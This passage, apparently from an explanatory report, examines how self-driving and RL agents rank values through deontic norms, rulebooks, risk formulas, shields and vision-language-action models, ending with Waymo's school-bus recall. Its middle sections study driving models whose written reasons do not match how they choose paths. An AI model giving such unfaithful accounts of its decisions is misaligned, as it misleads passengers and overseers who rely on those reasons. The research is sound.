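The user writes the norms in a *deontic* logic, which has operators for obligation, prohibition and permission. It extends ASP, the language of the 2023 car's rules. Some norms define terms. A hurricane counts as an emergency, and the shelter counts as a safe place, as does the home unless there is a risk of flooding. Other norms direct the taxi:

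- With a passenger on board, it must be at the destination. As long as it isn't, it must head there.
- In an emergency, it must be at a safe place. As long as it isn't, it must head there.

The second sentence of each norm is a *contrary-to-duty obligation*, which applies only when the taxi is already breaking another obligation. The taxi needs these obligations because it can't reach the destination or the shelter in one step.

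For every available action, the program works out which norms would apply and counts

violations = obligations left unfulfilled + prohibitions broken.

The program gives the agent only the actions that break the fewest norms, and the agent's learned policy chooses among them. If several actions tie and each breaks at least one norm, the program can compare the values behind the broken norms. Norms about the destination promote "Duty", and norms about emergencies promote "Safety", which ranks higher.

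Suppose a passenger asks to go east to a hotel during a hurricane, but the taxi heads west towards the shelter.

| Norm | East | West |
|---|---|---|
| Be at the destination | broken | broken |
| Head for the destination | kept | broken |
| Be at a safe place | broken | broken |
| Head for a safe place | broken | kept |
| Violations | 3 | 3 |

The counts are equal, so the ranking decides and the taxi goes west.

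If the passenger asks why, the program answers in two parts. The first part lists the reasons for each action: the plain facts (west leads towards the shelter), what those facts count as (the hurricane is an emergency), the resulting obligations and the number of violations. The second part explains why the reasons for going east weren't enough. It traces each obligation to the norm and the fact that triggered it, then compares the values: "east promotes Duty, but opposes Safety, and Safety > Duty".

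This answers the passenger's question much more directly than rules about distances in cells would, because it names the rejected action and the priority that ruled it out. But it explains only why the program allowed an action. If two actions pass the filter, the learned policy picks one, and the norms don't explain that choice.

Neufeld and van Berkel also measured the drawbacks of the norms. They trained an agent for two million steps and ran it for 100 episodes with and without the program.

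| Average per episode | Without norms | With norms |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers delivered | 98% | 55% |
| Violations: be at a safe place | 10.01 | 7.98 |
| Violations: head for a safe place | 6.97 | 0 |
| Violations: be at the destination | 2.66 | 6.24 |
| Violations: head for the destination | 0.39 | 0 |

With the norms, the taxi never failed to head for safety. It still spent about eight steps per episode violating the duty to be at a safe place, presumably because getting there takes time. Deliveries fell by almost half because the taxi sometimes waited at a safe place until time ran out. Not all of this drop is a failure, since the norms require the taxi to shelter from a hurricane, but the figures don't separate trips that the hurricane made unsafe from trips that the taxi could have completed.

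The results also don't test the ranking of values in the hotel example. In these runs, the taxi had permission not to be at the destination during an emergency. That permission cancels the destination duties, so going west breaks one norm and going east breaks two. The number of broken norms is then enough to choose a direction. Neufeld and van Berkel dropped the permission in the hotel example to create a conflict.

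A more serious problem is that the program counts violations before it applies the ranking of values. Suppose the user adds a third norm under Duty, to follow the passenger's directions. Going west now breaks four norms and going east still breaks three, so the program discards west and the taxi drives to the hotel in a hurricane, although Safety still ranks above Duty. Under the dictionary rule, no number of lower-ranked norms could have outweighed a safety norm. In this program, splitting one norm into two doubles its influence, so someone who read only the ranking would misjudge the taxi's priorities. The user can prevent such choices with permissions like the one for emergencies, but would have to foresee every conflict.

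### Ranked rulebooks

Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) developed *rulebooks*, which are sets of rules ranked in advance, for the self-driving cars of the company nuTonomy (*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*). Each rule is a function that scores how badly each possible outcome breaks it, with 0 for full compliance. For example, a speed rule can measure how long the car drives above 45 km/h, and a harm rule can measure the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies.

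A rulebook is a set of such rules with an order of priority, which may leave some pairs of rules unranked. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on a higher-ranked rule. If the rulebook ranks every pair of rules, this is the same as dictionary order.

In one of the paper's examples, a stationary vehicle partly blocks a self-driving car's lane. The car can squeeze past within its lane or cross the line to leave more room.

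| Rule | Squeeze past | Cross the line |
|---|---|---|
| Don't get stuck behind the vehicle | 0 | 0 |
| Keep enough clearance | 1 | 0 |
| Stay in the lane | 0 | 1 |
| Keep the path short | shorter | longer |

The rule about getting stuck ranks highest, and both paths satisfy it. If clearance comes next, crossing the line is better and the comparison stops there. If staying in the lane comes next, squeezing past is better. If the rulebook doesn't rank these two rules, neither path is better and the manufacturer can choose. The company's planning software produced the corresponding path when given each order.

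If the stationary vehicle were a pedestrian at the kerb, an inspector could check which of two rules comes first to see whether the car would leave its lane and make room for the pedestrian.

The inspector would also have to check the numbers inside the rules. Censi and colleagues define the clearance violation in their experiment as max(0, C₀ − distance), where C₀ is the required clearance. Any two paths that leave at least that much room tie on this rule, so lower-ranked rules decide between them. This threshold is a practical answer to the worry that a car with a strict order of values would stay parked to avoid tiny risks. But it makes C₀ as important as the ranking, since ranking clearance first gives little protection if C₀ is 20 centimetres. Censi and colleagues suggest learning such numbers from data so that cars adapt to the local driving culture.

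A readable ranking can also reveal priorities that many people would reject. In another experiment, two vehicles suddenly appear about 12 metres ahead and move towards the car, one in its own lane and one in the opposite lane. The car is travelling at 9.5 m/s and can brake at up to 3.5 m/s², so it needs 9.5²/(2 × 3.5), or about 12.9 metres, to stop. With a single rule against collisions, it swerves and hits the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path gives it more room to brake. If the rulebook ranks collisions that are the car's fault above collisions that others cause, the car stays in its lane and crashes at a higher speed into the vehicle driving on the wrong side. Readers can see that the second rulebook ranks avoiding blame above reducing the severity of the crash, and they can object to it.

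The company's rulebooks had about 15 rules for a limited area. Censi and colleagues estimate that covering all the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including "do not scare farm animals". They prove that three kinds of change never reverse an existing strict preference between outcomes: ranking two unranked rules, merging rules of equal rank, and adding a new rule at the bottom. A government could therefore set the most important priorities and leave the rest to manufacturers. They argue that it should, because engineers shouldn't choose priorities about safety and liability.

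### Weighing everyone's risk

Instead of ranking rules, a planner can add up the risks to everyone on the road. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe a planner that generates many possible trajectories, estimates the risk that each would pose to every road user, and drives the one with the lowest cost. As in EthicAR's cost, risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the expected harm, here on a scale from 0 to 1. The harm estimate uses the speeds and masses of those involved and the angle and area of impact, and deliberately leaves out age and gender. The risk part of the cost is

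w_B × average risk
+ w_E × average difference in risk between pairs of road users
+ w_M × (worst possible harm)^γ
− w_B × discount for responsibility.

The weights w set the importance of each principle. The third term does not depend on how likely the harm is, so an exponent γ of at least 1 reduces that term. The discount gives less weight to the risk to people who caused the danger, for instance by breaking a traffic rule.

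A hypothetical car is about to pass a cyclist. Squeezing past carries a risk of 0.001 for the passenger and 0.006 for the cyclist, while moving into the opposite lane carries a risk of 0.004 for each. Suppose that the worst possible harm is the same either way and nobody has broken a rule. If the average risk and the difference between the two risks have equal weight, squeezing past scores 0.0035 + 0.005 = 0.0085 and moving over scores 0.004 + 0 = 0.004, where lower is better. The car moves over because this shares the risk equally, even though it slightly raises the total risk.

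The planner adds costs for discomfort and delay to the cost of risk. It also has a maximum acceptable risk, and it allows a trajectory above this limit only when there is no valid alternative. In that case, it minimises the cost of risk alone.

Geisslinger and colleagues ran the planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios with equal weights and compared it with a selfish version that considered only the car's own risk. Among the 100 highest risks for each group of road users, the risks to pedestrians and cyclists were much lower than with the selfish version, while the car's own risk was similar. But the harm to other road users in the crashes that occurred was similar under both versions, which the researchers attribute to errors in the risk model and the small number of crashes.

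Because the formula is public, readers can also find its mistakes. The average risk is divided by the number of road users, n, but the discount, as printed, is not. If someone's responsibility is r, these two terms multiply their risk by w_B × (1/n − r). With ten road users and a responsibility of 0.2, the result is negative, so this part of the formula rewards the planner for putting that person in more danger. Geisslinger and colleagues state that they want to rule this out, so they probably left out a division. Their simulations didn't use the discount. Finding a similar fault in a trained network would be much harder.

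But the weights are easy to misread. Equal weights don't give the principles equal influence, because a worst possible harm of 0.5 is over a hundred times larger than an average risk of 0.004 unless γ shrinks it. An inspector also has to check whose risk the formula measures. Risk in motion planning usually means potential harm to the automated vehicle, according to *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026), which proposes a planner that can switch between the perspectives of all road users.

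### Explaining a safety shield

The rulebook and the risk formula replace the learned policy with a planner, while a *shield* leaves the policy in place and blocks its most dangerous actions. The shield uses a model of the world to calculate how likely each action is to lead to a safety violation, assuming the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. It blocks any action whose probability of a violation is above a chosen limit. If every action is above the limit, it allows only the safest one.

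A shield is usually a huge table, no easier for people to read than a neural network. Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, explain it with three levels of trees. In their illustration, a car is at position 3 and an object is at position 7. Because the distance is between 3 and 10 metres, the first tree classifies the situation as critical, meaning that only some actions are safe. The second shows that the car has to brake because the distance is under 5 metres. The third shows that if the car kept its speed, it would reach position 5, and from there even braking would end in a collision.

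They tested this on a simulated highway where the shield keeps the car at least 20 metres from other vehicles. The table gives the size of the shield and of the trees, counting both questions and end points.

| Highway | Entries in the shield | One tree for the whole shield | First-level tree | Average second-level tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Two lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
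| Three lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
| Three lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 |

These trees are also extracted, but the first-level tree classifies every situation exactly as the shield does. This is possible because the shield is a finite table that a program can check entry by entry. The explanation can still be wrong about the world. On the three-lane highway with variable speed, the model of the highway wasn't fully accurate, so a few crashes happened during training even though the shield was set to allow no risk.

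The trees also explain only what the shield forbids. In a safe situation, the shield allows every action and the learned policy chooses one. That policy, which nobody can read, would therefore determine how much room to give a pedestrian beyond the required minimum. Rieder and colleagues haven't yet tested whether people understand the trees.

### A planner that reports on its rules

Ye, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Explain While Planning*, build the rules into training. They start with a *diffusion planner*, a neural network that has learned from recordings of human driving to turn random noise into a trajectory step by step. They then train it further with penalties for breaking six rules. The weights are 2.5 for avoiding collisions, 1.5 for making progress, 0.8 each for staying in the lane, keeping to the speed limit and driving comfortably, and 0.5 for staying within the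 car's physical limits.

On the hardest test set of the driving benchmark nuPlan, the planner's collision score rose from 86.95 to 92.10, while its progress score fell from 92.65 to 90.07 (higher is better for both). Further training without the rules had already raised the collision score to 88.42, so the rules account for about 3.7 of the 5.2 points. The overall score improved on two of the three test sets. On the third, it fell from 82.70 to 81.37, mostly because the car made less progress.

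The planner also reports a *pressure* for each rule, which measures how strongly the rule's penalty would change if the trajectory changed slightly. Calculating this exactly takes too long while driving, so a small additional network estimates it. The strongest rule was the same under the estimate and the exact calculation in 71 to 72 per cent of cases. Higher collision pressure tended to precede a higher collision risk, but the correlation was only 0.16 on the one test set with detailed results.

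This is closer to a post hoc explanation than it might seem, given that the rules are built in. Ye and colleagues trained the additional network after training the planner, and its reports don't affect the driving. The pressure also doesn't measure how much a rule influenced the trajectory. A rule's penalty is almost flat once the trajectory satisfies the rule, so a car that gave a pedestrian plenty of room because of the collision rule would report almost no collision pressure. The reports could help engineers find rules that a trajectory is breaking or nearly breaking, but they would often mislead a passenger who took them as the car's reasons.

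### Learning norms from people

A program can derive norms that people would otherwise write by hand. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) derives ethical principles from cases that ethicists have judged. Like the 2023 study, it uses inductive logic programming, but its examples are people's judgements about what an agent should do instead of recordings of what an agent did.

*Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (Liao, Anderson and Anderson, 2018) describes how this works. Each case compares two actions and uses whole numbers to score how well each action satisfies each duty. A principle consists of one or more clauses, and each clause sets a minimum difference between the two actions' scores for every duty. The first action is preferable if the differences meet all the minimums in at least one clause. The program starts with the lowest possible minimums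 and raises them until the principle no longer gives any answer that the ethicists rejected.

Suppose that scores run from −2 to 2 and ethicists prefer stopping hard for a pedestrian (2 for preventing harm, −1 for comfort) to driving on (−2 and 1). The differences are 4 and −2, or −4 and 2 if the actions are swapped. If the minimum difference is −4 for both scores, each action is preferable to the other under the principle. Raising the minimum for preventing harm to −3 means that driving on is no longer preferable to stopping. But an action that scores three points worse on preventing harm than the alternative would still be preferable, and only more cases can correct that. Like the rules for the 2023 car, a learned norm can be much too general if the examples don't cover the important differences.

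The system has mainly been used in a robot that assists elderly people, with seven duties such as minimising harm and respecting autonomy. A workshop paper on the system, *GENETH*, points out that each clause can be traced back to the cases behind it, so people can use those cases to justify an action. But according to Liao and colleagues, the robot couldn't explain its own choices because much of this knowledge remained implicit, so they first had to translate it into a formal system of arguments.

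In *Symplex*, Deane and Ray (2025) learn norms from demonstrations of good driving in a traffic simulator. Whenever their agent's policy favours an action that the experts never took in the same situation, the program treats the action as a likely violation and searches for a general rule that forbids it. The agent then trains with a penalty for breaking the rule, and the process repeats. This taught the agent to stay on the road and not to enter a junction on a red light.

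The penalties also allow exceptions. When the researchers added demonstrations of cars avoiding a pothole, the agent learned that it must not drive into the pothole. It then briefly left the road to avoid it, because newer rules carry larger penalties than older ones. That worked here, but it means the ranking depends on the order in which the agent learns the rules. If the agent learned to avoid potholes after learning to protect pedestrians, hitting a pothole would carry the larger penalty. Deane and Ray let people correct the rules during training, which would be a good time to check for this problem. Experts may also avoid an action out of habit or by chance, so never doing it doesn't prove that a norm forbids it.

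Symplex's rules look much like those extracted from the 2023 car, but they are norms, which state what an agent should do, while extracted rules describe what it does. If a car enters a junction on red, the norm against doing so is still correct, but an extracted rule that predicted the car would stop is wrong. A list of norms is therefore no evidence about behaviour unless something enforces them. The taxi's program does this by removing forbidden actions. Symplex only penalises them, so someone still has to check whether the agent learned to obey.

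### Objections to written norms

Varys, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *HAVA*, consider it impractical to write down every norm that matters in a complex environment such as a road, partly because many social norms are unwritten. If an agent learns the norms from data instead, nobody can verify that it has learned all the important ones. They therefore write the mandatory safety and legal norms by hand and have the agent learn the social ones from data. The agent can't break a mandatory norm, because the program replaces any forbidden action with a permitted one. If the agent breaks a social norm, it loses "reputation", which reduces its rewards until it has behaved well for a while.

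This keeps safety norms above social ones, but the strength of the social norms still depends on a number. In a small grid world with a lawn the agent should avoid, the agent did best by crossing the lawn if regaining its reputation took four steps, and by walking round it if that took nine. Written norms also make some omissions easier to notice. A reader can see that a list has no rule about cyclists, whereas extracted rules may omit cyclists only because the vocabulary had no term for them.

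Conflicts between norms are a weaker objection, since rankings and weights exist to resolve them. The taxi shows that the method of resolving them needs as much scrutiny as the norms themselves. A related objection is that somebody has to choose the ranking, and people disagree about it. That's true, but a trained agent also makes these trade-offs, and an engineer who adjusts reward numbers until the driving looks right is influencing them without telling anyone. Geisslinger and colleagues leave their weights to a future social consensus, which may never come, but people can still argue about weights more easily when they are published.

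The objection about perception is harder to answer. Like extracted rules, written norms don't help if the car fails to detect a pedestrian, and neural networks usually do the detecting. Geisslinger and colleagues also use a neural network to predict where everyone will move. If it wrongly predicts that a child will stay on the pavement, the formula will produce a readable justification for driving on. Written norms do at least make it possible to distinguish two causes of a crash. If the records show that the car detected the pedestrian and drove on, the fault was in the norms or their ranking. If it never detected the pedestrian, the fault was in its perception. This works only if the software lists what it has detected in a separate step.

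Performance may also suffer, as it did for the taxi, but the loss varies widely and sometimes there is none. Ye and colleagues' planner lost about one to three points of progress. Rieder and colleagues trained an agent to cross a slippery frozen lake with holes, and it learned to reach the goal only with the shield. Without it, the agent stayed near the start, presumably because it kept falling in when it explored.

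### When extraction is still needed

For a new agent, building norms in seems better than extracting them afterwards, at least for priorities that people can state clearly. But assessors often have to judge agents that others have already trained without written norms, and then extraction and testing are the only options.

Extraction is also useful for agents with built-in norms. A shield or filter often leaves several actions open, and extracted rules could show how the learned policy chooses among them. For example, they might reveal that a car always passes pedestrians at the minimum distance its norms allow, which the written norms alone would not show.

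If the norms only affect training, as in Symplex and the diffusion planner, an assessor could compare them with rules extracted from the trained agent. A solver could search for situations in which an extracted rule yields an action that a norm forbids, and the assessor could then test the agent in those situations.

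## What can outsiders learn about the values of cars now on the road?

Extracting rules from an agent requires recording its choices in many situations or testing it in new ones. Outsiders can't do this with a commercial fleet. They can only watch the cars, read what developers publish, and wait for officials to require more disclosure. The cars' software is also much harder to express as rules than the grid-world car's policy.

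### From grid cells to camera images

The 2023 car's simulator supplied exact facts such as `ped_pos(down, 3)`, but a real car has to infer from sensor data whether a pedestrian is there. *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) distinguishes two designs. A *modular* system has separate components for perception, localisation, planning and control. It usually produces a list of detected objects, and an assessor with access to that list could write rules about it. An *end-to-end* system is a single network that turns sensor data into driving commands. It doesn't need such a list, and its errors are harder to trace.

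The chip company NVIDIA has published an unusually full description of an end-to-end system in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025). The system takes in images from several cameras at several moments, plus the car's recent movement. It outputs an acceleration and a curvature for each of 64 steps, a tenth of a second apart, so it chooses 128 numbers, whereas the grid car chose one move. NVIDIA tested the system in a car on city streets. It built versions with 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters, while the readable lane-keeping tree that Paleja and colleagues trained had 125.

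For most of its training, the system also has no table of rewards like the grid car's, because it starts by imitating recorded human driving. Nobody wrote down a priority for pedestrians over passengers, so any priority it gives them comes mostly from how those drivers behaved.

Extracting rules from such a network would mean translating the whole network into a readable model. Atakishiyev and colleagues include this category in their table of explanation methods for end-to-end driving, but list the relevant studies as "Not available". Samadi and colleagues did something similar when they extracted highway rules, but their agent drove in a simulator, using schematic overhead images.

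### One network that produces a reason and a path

Some driving networks produce explanations in words. In 2023 the British company Wayve presented LINGO-1, which generated commentary on driving. In 2024 it presented LINGO-2, which generates commentary and also drives. Researchers use the term *vision-language-action model* for a network that takes in images and produces both text and driving actions.

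Alpamayo first generates a sentence that links a decision to its cause, for example that the car will stop to yield to a pedestrian on the crosswalk. NVIDIA calls this sentence a "chain of causation". A second network, the *action expert*, then produces the path. According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), the action expert can use the first network's stored calculations for everything it has processed, including the images, the car's movements and the sentence. So the path can depend on the stated reason but doesn't have to, because the action expert can get everything it needs from the images.

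The action expert learns by *flow matching*. For each recorded human drive, a program mixes the recorded action *a* with random noise *ε*:

z = (1 − t)ε + ta, with t between 0 and 1.

The network takes z as input and learns to output a − ε, the direction from the noise to the action. Suppose the driver's acceleration was −2, the noise is 1 and t is 0.5. Then z is −0.5 and the correct output is −3. Half of the path remains, so adding half of −3 to −0.5 gives −2, the driver's acceleration. On the road, the network starts from pure noise and reaches an action in several such steps.

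The first network separately learns to reproduce explanations that people and software wrote for recorded drives. It therefore learns to give the reason a labeller would have given for a human driver's action. Neither training target requires the explanation to agree with the path, so NVIDIA added a stage of reinforcement learning that rewards agreement. It reports that this improved consistency between reasoning and action by 37 per cent.

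The survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes other models in which the text and the path come from the same visual features but the path doesn't depend on the text. The text may then be a plausible explanation of a decision that the network reached in some other way.

Gammelli and Pavone (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish *functional* reasoning, which improves the driving, from *faithful* reasoning, which reflects how the network made its decision. Alpamayo-R1's reasoning may well be functional. NVIDIA reports up to 12 per cent better planning on difficult cases than a version that produces only paths, and 35 per cent fewer departures from the road in simulation. These gains don't show that the reasoning is faithful. When Gammelli and Pavone had people rate a driving model's reasoning, higher-rated reasoning did not consistently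 go with better paths. Their training method raised faithfulness by 4 per cent over the best existing method for aligning reasons with actions, which suggests that the problem is hard to fix through training.

### Changing the reason or the scene

If the stated reason affects the driving, changing the reason should change the path. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested this on four models that anyone can download. They kept the camera images fixed, replaced the model's own text with an edited version, and measured how far the path moved on average. Any change of wording might move the path a little, so for each scene they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase. For comparison, they also measured how far the path moved when they blanked the camera images.

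The table gives the results in metres. The AutoVLA and ORION models drove in scenes from the DriveLM dataset. AutoVLA also drove in scenes from NVIDIA's own dataset, as did the two Alpamayo models.

| Model | Text deleted | Text replaced with dots | Decision rewritten | Decision negated | Decision from another scene | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA (DriveLM) | 0.450 | 0.393 | 0.196 | 0.016 | 0.012 | 2.37 |
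| ORION (DriveLM) | 0.178 | 0.194 | −0.018 | 0.107 | 0.022 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA (NVIDIA) | 0.667 | 0.440 | 0.261 | 0.037 | 0.112 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.219 | 0.027 | 0.483 | 0.101 | 0.070 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.005 | 0.098 | 0.639 | 0.600 | 0.475 | 3.28 |

Removing the text affected AutoVLA and ORION more than changing its meaning did. Reversing the decision in ORION's text had no more effect than a paraphrase. Alpamayo-1.5 did respond to meaning, but the largest effect was only about a fifth of the effect of blanking the cameras. Deleting its text moved the path hardly more than rewording it did, so its own sentences seem to add little to what the action expert gets from the images.

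Blanking the cameras is a harsh comparison, though. The rewritten decision moved the end of Alpamayo-1.5's path about two metres more than a paraphrase did, which could matter a great deal on a narrow street. A car also has a good safety reason to ignore a false sentence. If the text describes the road as clear but a camera shows a pedestrian, the car should stop. But the more a car relies on its cameras and ignores its text, the less a reader can learn from the text about why it stopped.

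Manalu and colleagues also checked whether the models' unedited sentences matched their driving. In scenes where the model's text included a plan to move left or right, they checked which side the path ended on. AutoVLA's path matched in 187 of 202 DriveLM scenes, Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121 and Alpamayo-1.5's in 71 of 155. Both Alpamayo results are about what chance would produce.

This probably understates how well the Alpamayo models' paths match their written reasoning. Many of their sentences describe a small "nudge" around an obstacle, and a car that moves left around a parked truck and then returns to its lane may end up on neither side, or on the right if the road bends that way. The end of a path is a better measure for turns at junctions. AutoVLA's left and right paths ended a median of seven metres apart, so many of them were probably turns.

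AutoVLA scores well because it nearly always goes where its text indicates, but editing the text hardly changes where it goes. The text and the path probably both follow from the images and the navigation instruction, so the good score doesn't show that the text determines the path. Rudin's objection to post hoc explanation applies here too.

In another experiment, covering 425 cases across three models, the researchers erased the object given as the reason in a model's output, along with its shadow and reflections, and ran the model again from scratch. The new sentences never mentioned the missing object, which is encouraging, but the paths didn't always match the new sentences. In one example, Alpamayo-1.5's original sentence gave a stopped truck as the reason for nudging right. With the truck erased, the new sentence gave another vehicle as the reason for nudging left, but the path was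 almost the same as before. The researchers don't report how often this happened.

In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models which things in a scene affect the car. For example, a green light causes the car to drive on, a pedestrian waiting by the crosswalk could cause it to stop, and a car parked on the shoulder is irrelevant. The best model answered 70.6 per cent of 7,285 questions correctly, when guessing would give 45.8 per cent. Alpamayo-1.5 scored 36.9 per cent, although the general-purpose model it is closest to scored highest. Answers in the wrong format counted as wrong, which may partly explain why Alpamayo-1.5 scored below chance.

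Models that answered questions better didn't drive noticeably better. The correlation between a model's score and the error in its path was −0.1, which Chembu and colleagues take as evidence that language and driving are separate. But with only 13 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5. Chembu and colleagues also replaced the models' reasoning in one scene, and Alpamayo-1.5's path didn't change at all. That conflicts with what Manalu and colleagues found over 349 scenes, which is stronger evidence because the experiment was larger.

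None of these experiments put two values in conflict, but the same method could. A researcher could take a scene where the car brakes gently for a distant pedestrian, edit the images to move the pedestrian much closer, and see whether the car brakes harder than its passengers would like. Agent B, the hypothetical car that ranks comfort above safety, would fail this test even if its sentences were considerate. But the test requires a copy of the model, which the companies that run taxi fleets don't give to outsiders.

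### Networks that show where they look

Another approach is to make the network's internal calculations easier to inspect. In *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Mirzaie and Rosenhahn (2025) trained a network that drives in the CARLA simulator using a single front camera. Such a network calculates many *feature maps*, grids of numbers that show where in the image it has found some pattern. Several maps usually respond to the same place, which makes it hard to tell what each contributes.

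The researchers added a training term that rewards maps for responding to different places. It adds up the strongest response at each position across all maps. If two equally strong maps both respond only at position 1, the total is 1, but it rises to 2 if one of them responds at position 2 instead, so training favors maps that respond at different positions. The real calculation also scales each map by its overall strength.

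With Mirzaie and Rosenhahn's network, people can see which parts of the image contributed to a steering or braking command, and this didn't make the driving worse. They report that the network broke fewer traffic rules than the leading entries on a public CARLA ranking and completed more of its routes.

But a map of where a network responds doesn't show what it does with the information. Agents A and B would both respond strongly to a pedestrian 15 metres ahead, but only A would stop. Similar maps failed to show people what the Pong and Ms. Pacman agents were doing. Sharper maps may help engineers find a network that responds to the wrong objects, but evidence of how a network ranks its values has to come from another source.

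### Driverless taxis and school buses

In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis repeatedly stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove past them.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation on 17 October in response to media reports, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations using cameras on its buses. It asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children travelled to and from school. NHTSA's defects office director, Topka, wrote to ask Waymo whether it had done so, whether it had a software fix, and whether it would file a recall for it. The district said Waymo refused to stop operating at those times,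 according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*.

Waymo filed a recall and explained it in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software had features to avoid holding up "priority vehicles", which included public buses and school buses. A taxi waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was in the bus's way, and would then drive on to clear the path.

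These features existed before the fault, which appeared only after a software release on 20 August changed how the taxis predicted other road users' intentions. The software then began to classify a taxi that had stopped for a bus as holding up that bus. The first known case was on 22 September. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, and the company updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. It reported 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

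According to the report, Waymo's software acted on the wrong priority by ranking getting out of another vehicle's way above staying stopped for a school bus with its signals on, and an update reversed that order. That is an unusually direct statement about priorities from a company with a fleet on the road. Waymo doesn't disclose whether the old order was a written rule, a set of weights or something a network had learned.

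Violations continued after the fix. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but doesn't regulate, gives its preliminary findings on one from 12 January 2026 in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo taxi was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus in Austin. It then sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant in Michigan. The assistant answered "No", and the taxi drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

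By late January, Austin had counted 23 incidents and Atlanta nine, according to *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026). In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to find out whether Waymo's fix had been adequate. The regulator found that most of the incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix, according to *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026). Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (The Straits Times) reports.

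The company also told CBS News that it was confident its cars performed better around school buses than human drivers, and that Austin used to record more than 10,000 violations a year by humans. That may be true, but there are far more human drivers, and the company gave no rate for either group. Waymo's own figure of "thousands" of school-bus encounters a week allows a rough estimate for its cars. At 2,000 a week, 12 citations in about seven weeks would be roughly one in 1,170 encounters. A test of 1,000 similar encounters would have had about a 40 per cent chance of missing the fault. The true rate was probably higher, since not every violation leads to a citation and many encounters involve a moving bus.

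### What readable rules would have added

Suppose the software before the recall had followed these rules, which are a guess based on Waymo's description:

```
priority_vehicle(V) :- school_bus(V).
proceed :- priority_vehicle(V), impeding(V).
stay :- school_bus(V), lights_flashing(V), not proceed.
```

The taxi's rules count a school bus as a priority vehicle. The taxi proceeds if it is impeding a priority vehicle, and it stays put for a flashing school bus only if no rule makes it proceed. An assessor could use a solver to check whether the rules ever yield `proceed` while a school bus has its lights flashing. The solver would return the case in which the taxi is impeding that bus.

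It would have returned the same case before August 2025, when the fault hadn't yet shown up on the road. The release changed how often `impeding` came out true, but the two considerations may have been in the wrong order all along. Good behaviour until then was weak evidence that the order was right, because the two rarely conflicted. If this reconstruction is roughly right, readable rules could have revealed the problem before any taxi passed a bus.

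The regulator could also have checked the fix. Reversing the order gives:

```
stay :- school_bus(V), lights_flashing(V).
proceed :- priority_vehicle(V), impeding(V), not stay.
```

Now the software can never conclude `proceed` while `lights_flashing` for a school bus is among its facts. A solver could prove this instantly, so NHTSA would not have needed a year of incidents to find out whether the new order was right.

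But the proof would not have prevented the incident on 12 January. The taxi had stopped, and its question to the remote assistant suggests that the software had not identified the signals with confidence. Once the assistant answered "No", the fact `lights_flashing` was presumably missing, and the corrected rules only make the taxi stay stopped when that fact is present. The relevant priority was whether a remote person's answer overrides what the car's sensors can still detect, and an assessor would have had to ask about that separately. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

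So a wrong ranking of considerations and a wrong answer about the facts led to the same visible behaviour, a taxi driving past a stopped bus. Nobody could distinguish the two errors from the bus camera footage. That required a company filing and an official investigation, both of which came after children had been put at risk. If Waymo's priorities existed only as numbers in a large network, the rules would not have helped either until someone had extracted them and shown that they matched the network.

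A separate NHTSA investigation concerns an everyday choice that crash tests rarely cover. In January 2026, a Waymo taxi in Santa Monica, California, hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked vehicle near a school. The child had minor injuries. Waymo stated that the taxi braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before contact, and that by its own model an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14. Those figures describe how the car reacted, but NHTSA is also examining how it is meant to behave near schools at drop-off time, Blad reports, including how fast it should be going before anyone runs out. Slower driving there would delay passengers by a few seconds, and outsiders can't see how much weight the software gives that delay.

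### What the law requires

Germany has written a ranking of values into its Road Traffic Act. Since 2021, section 1e has required autonomous vehicles to have an accident-avoidance system. When harm to different legal interests is unavoidable, the system must give the highest priority to protecting human life. If human lives are in danger whatever the vehicle does, the system must not weigh people by personal characteristics such as age or sex. The Act also requires a risk assessment from the manufacturer and stored data on events such as collisions and near-collisions, but not an explanation of how the software ranks values in ordinary traffic. The ranking in section 1e doesn't cover decisions such as how much room to leave a pedestrian at the kerb, because harm is avoidable in those cases.

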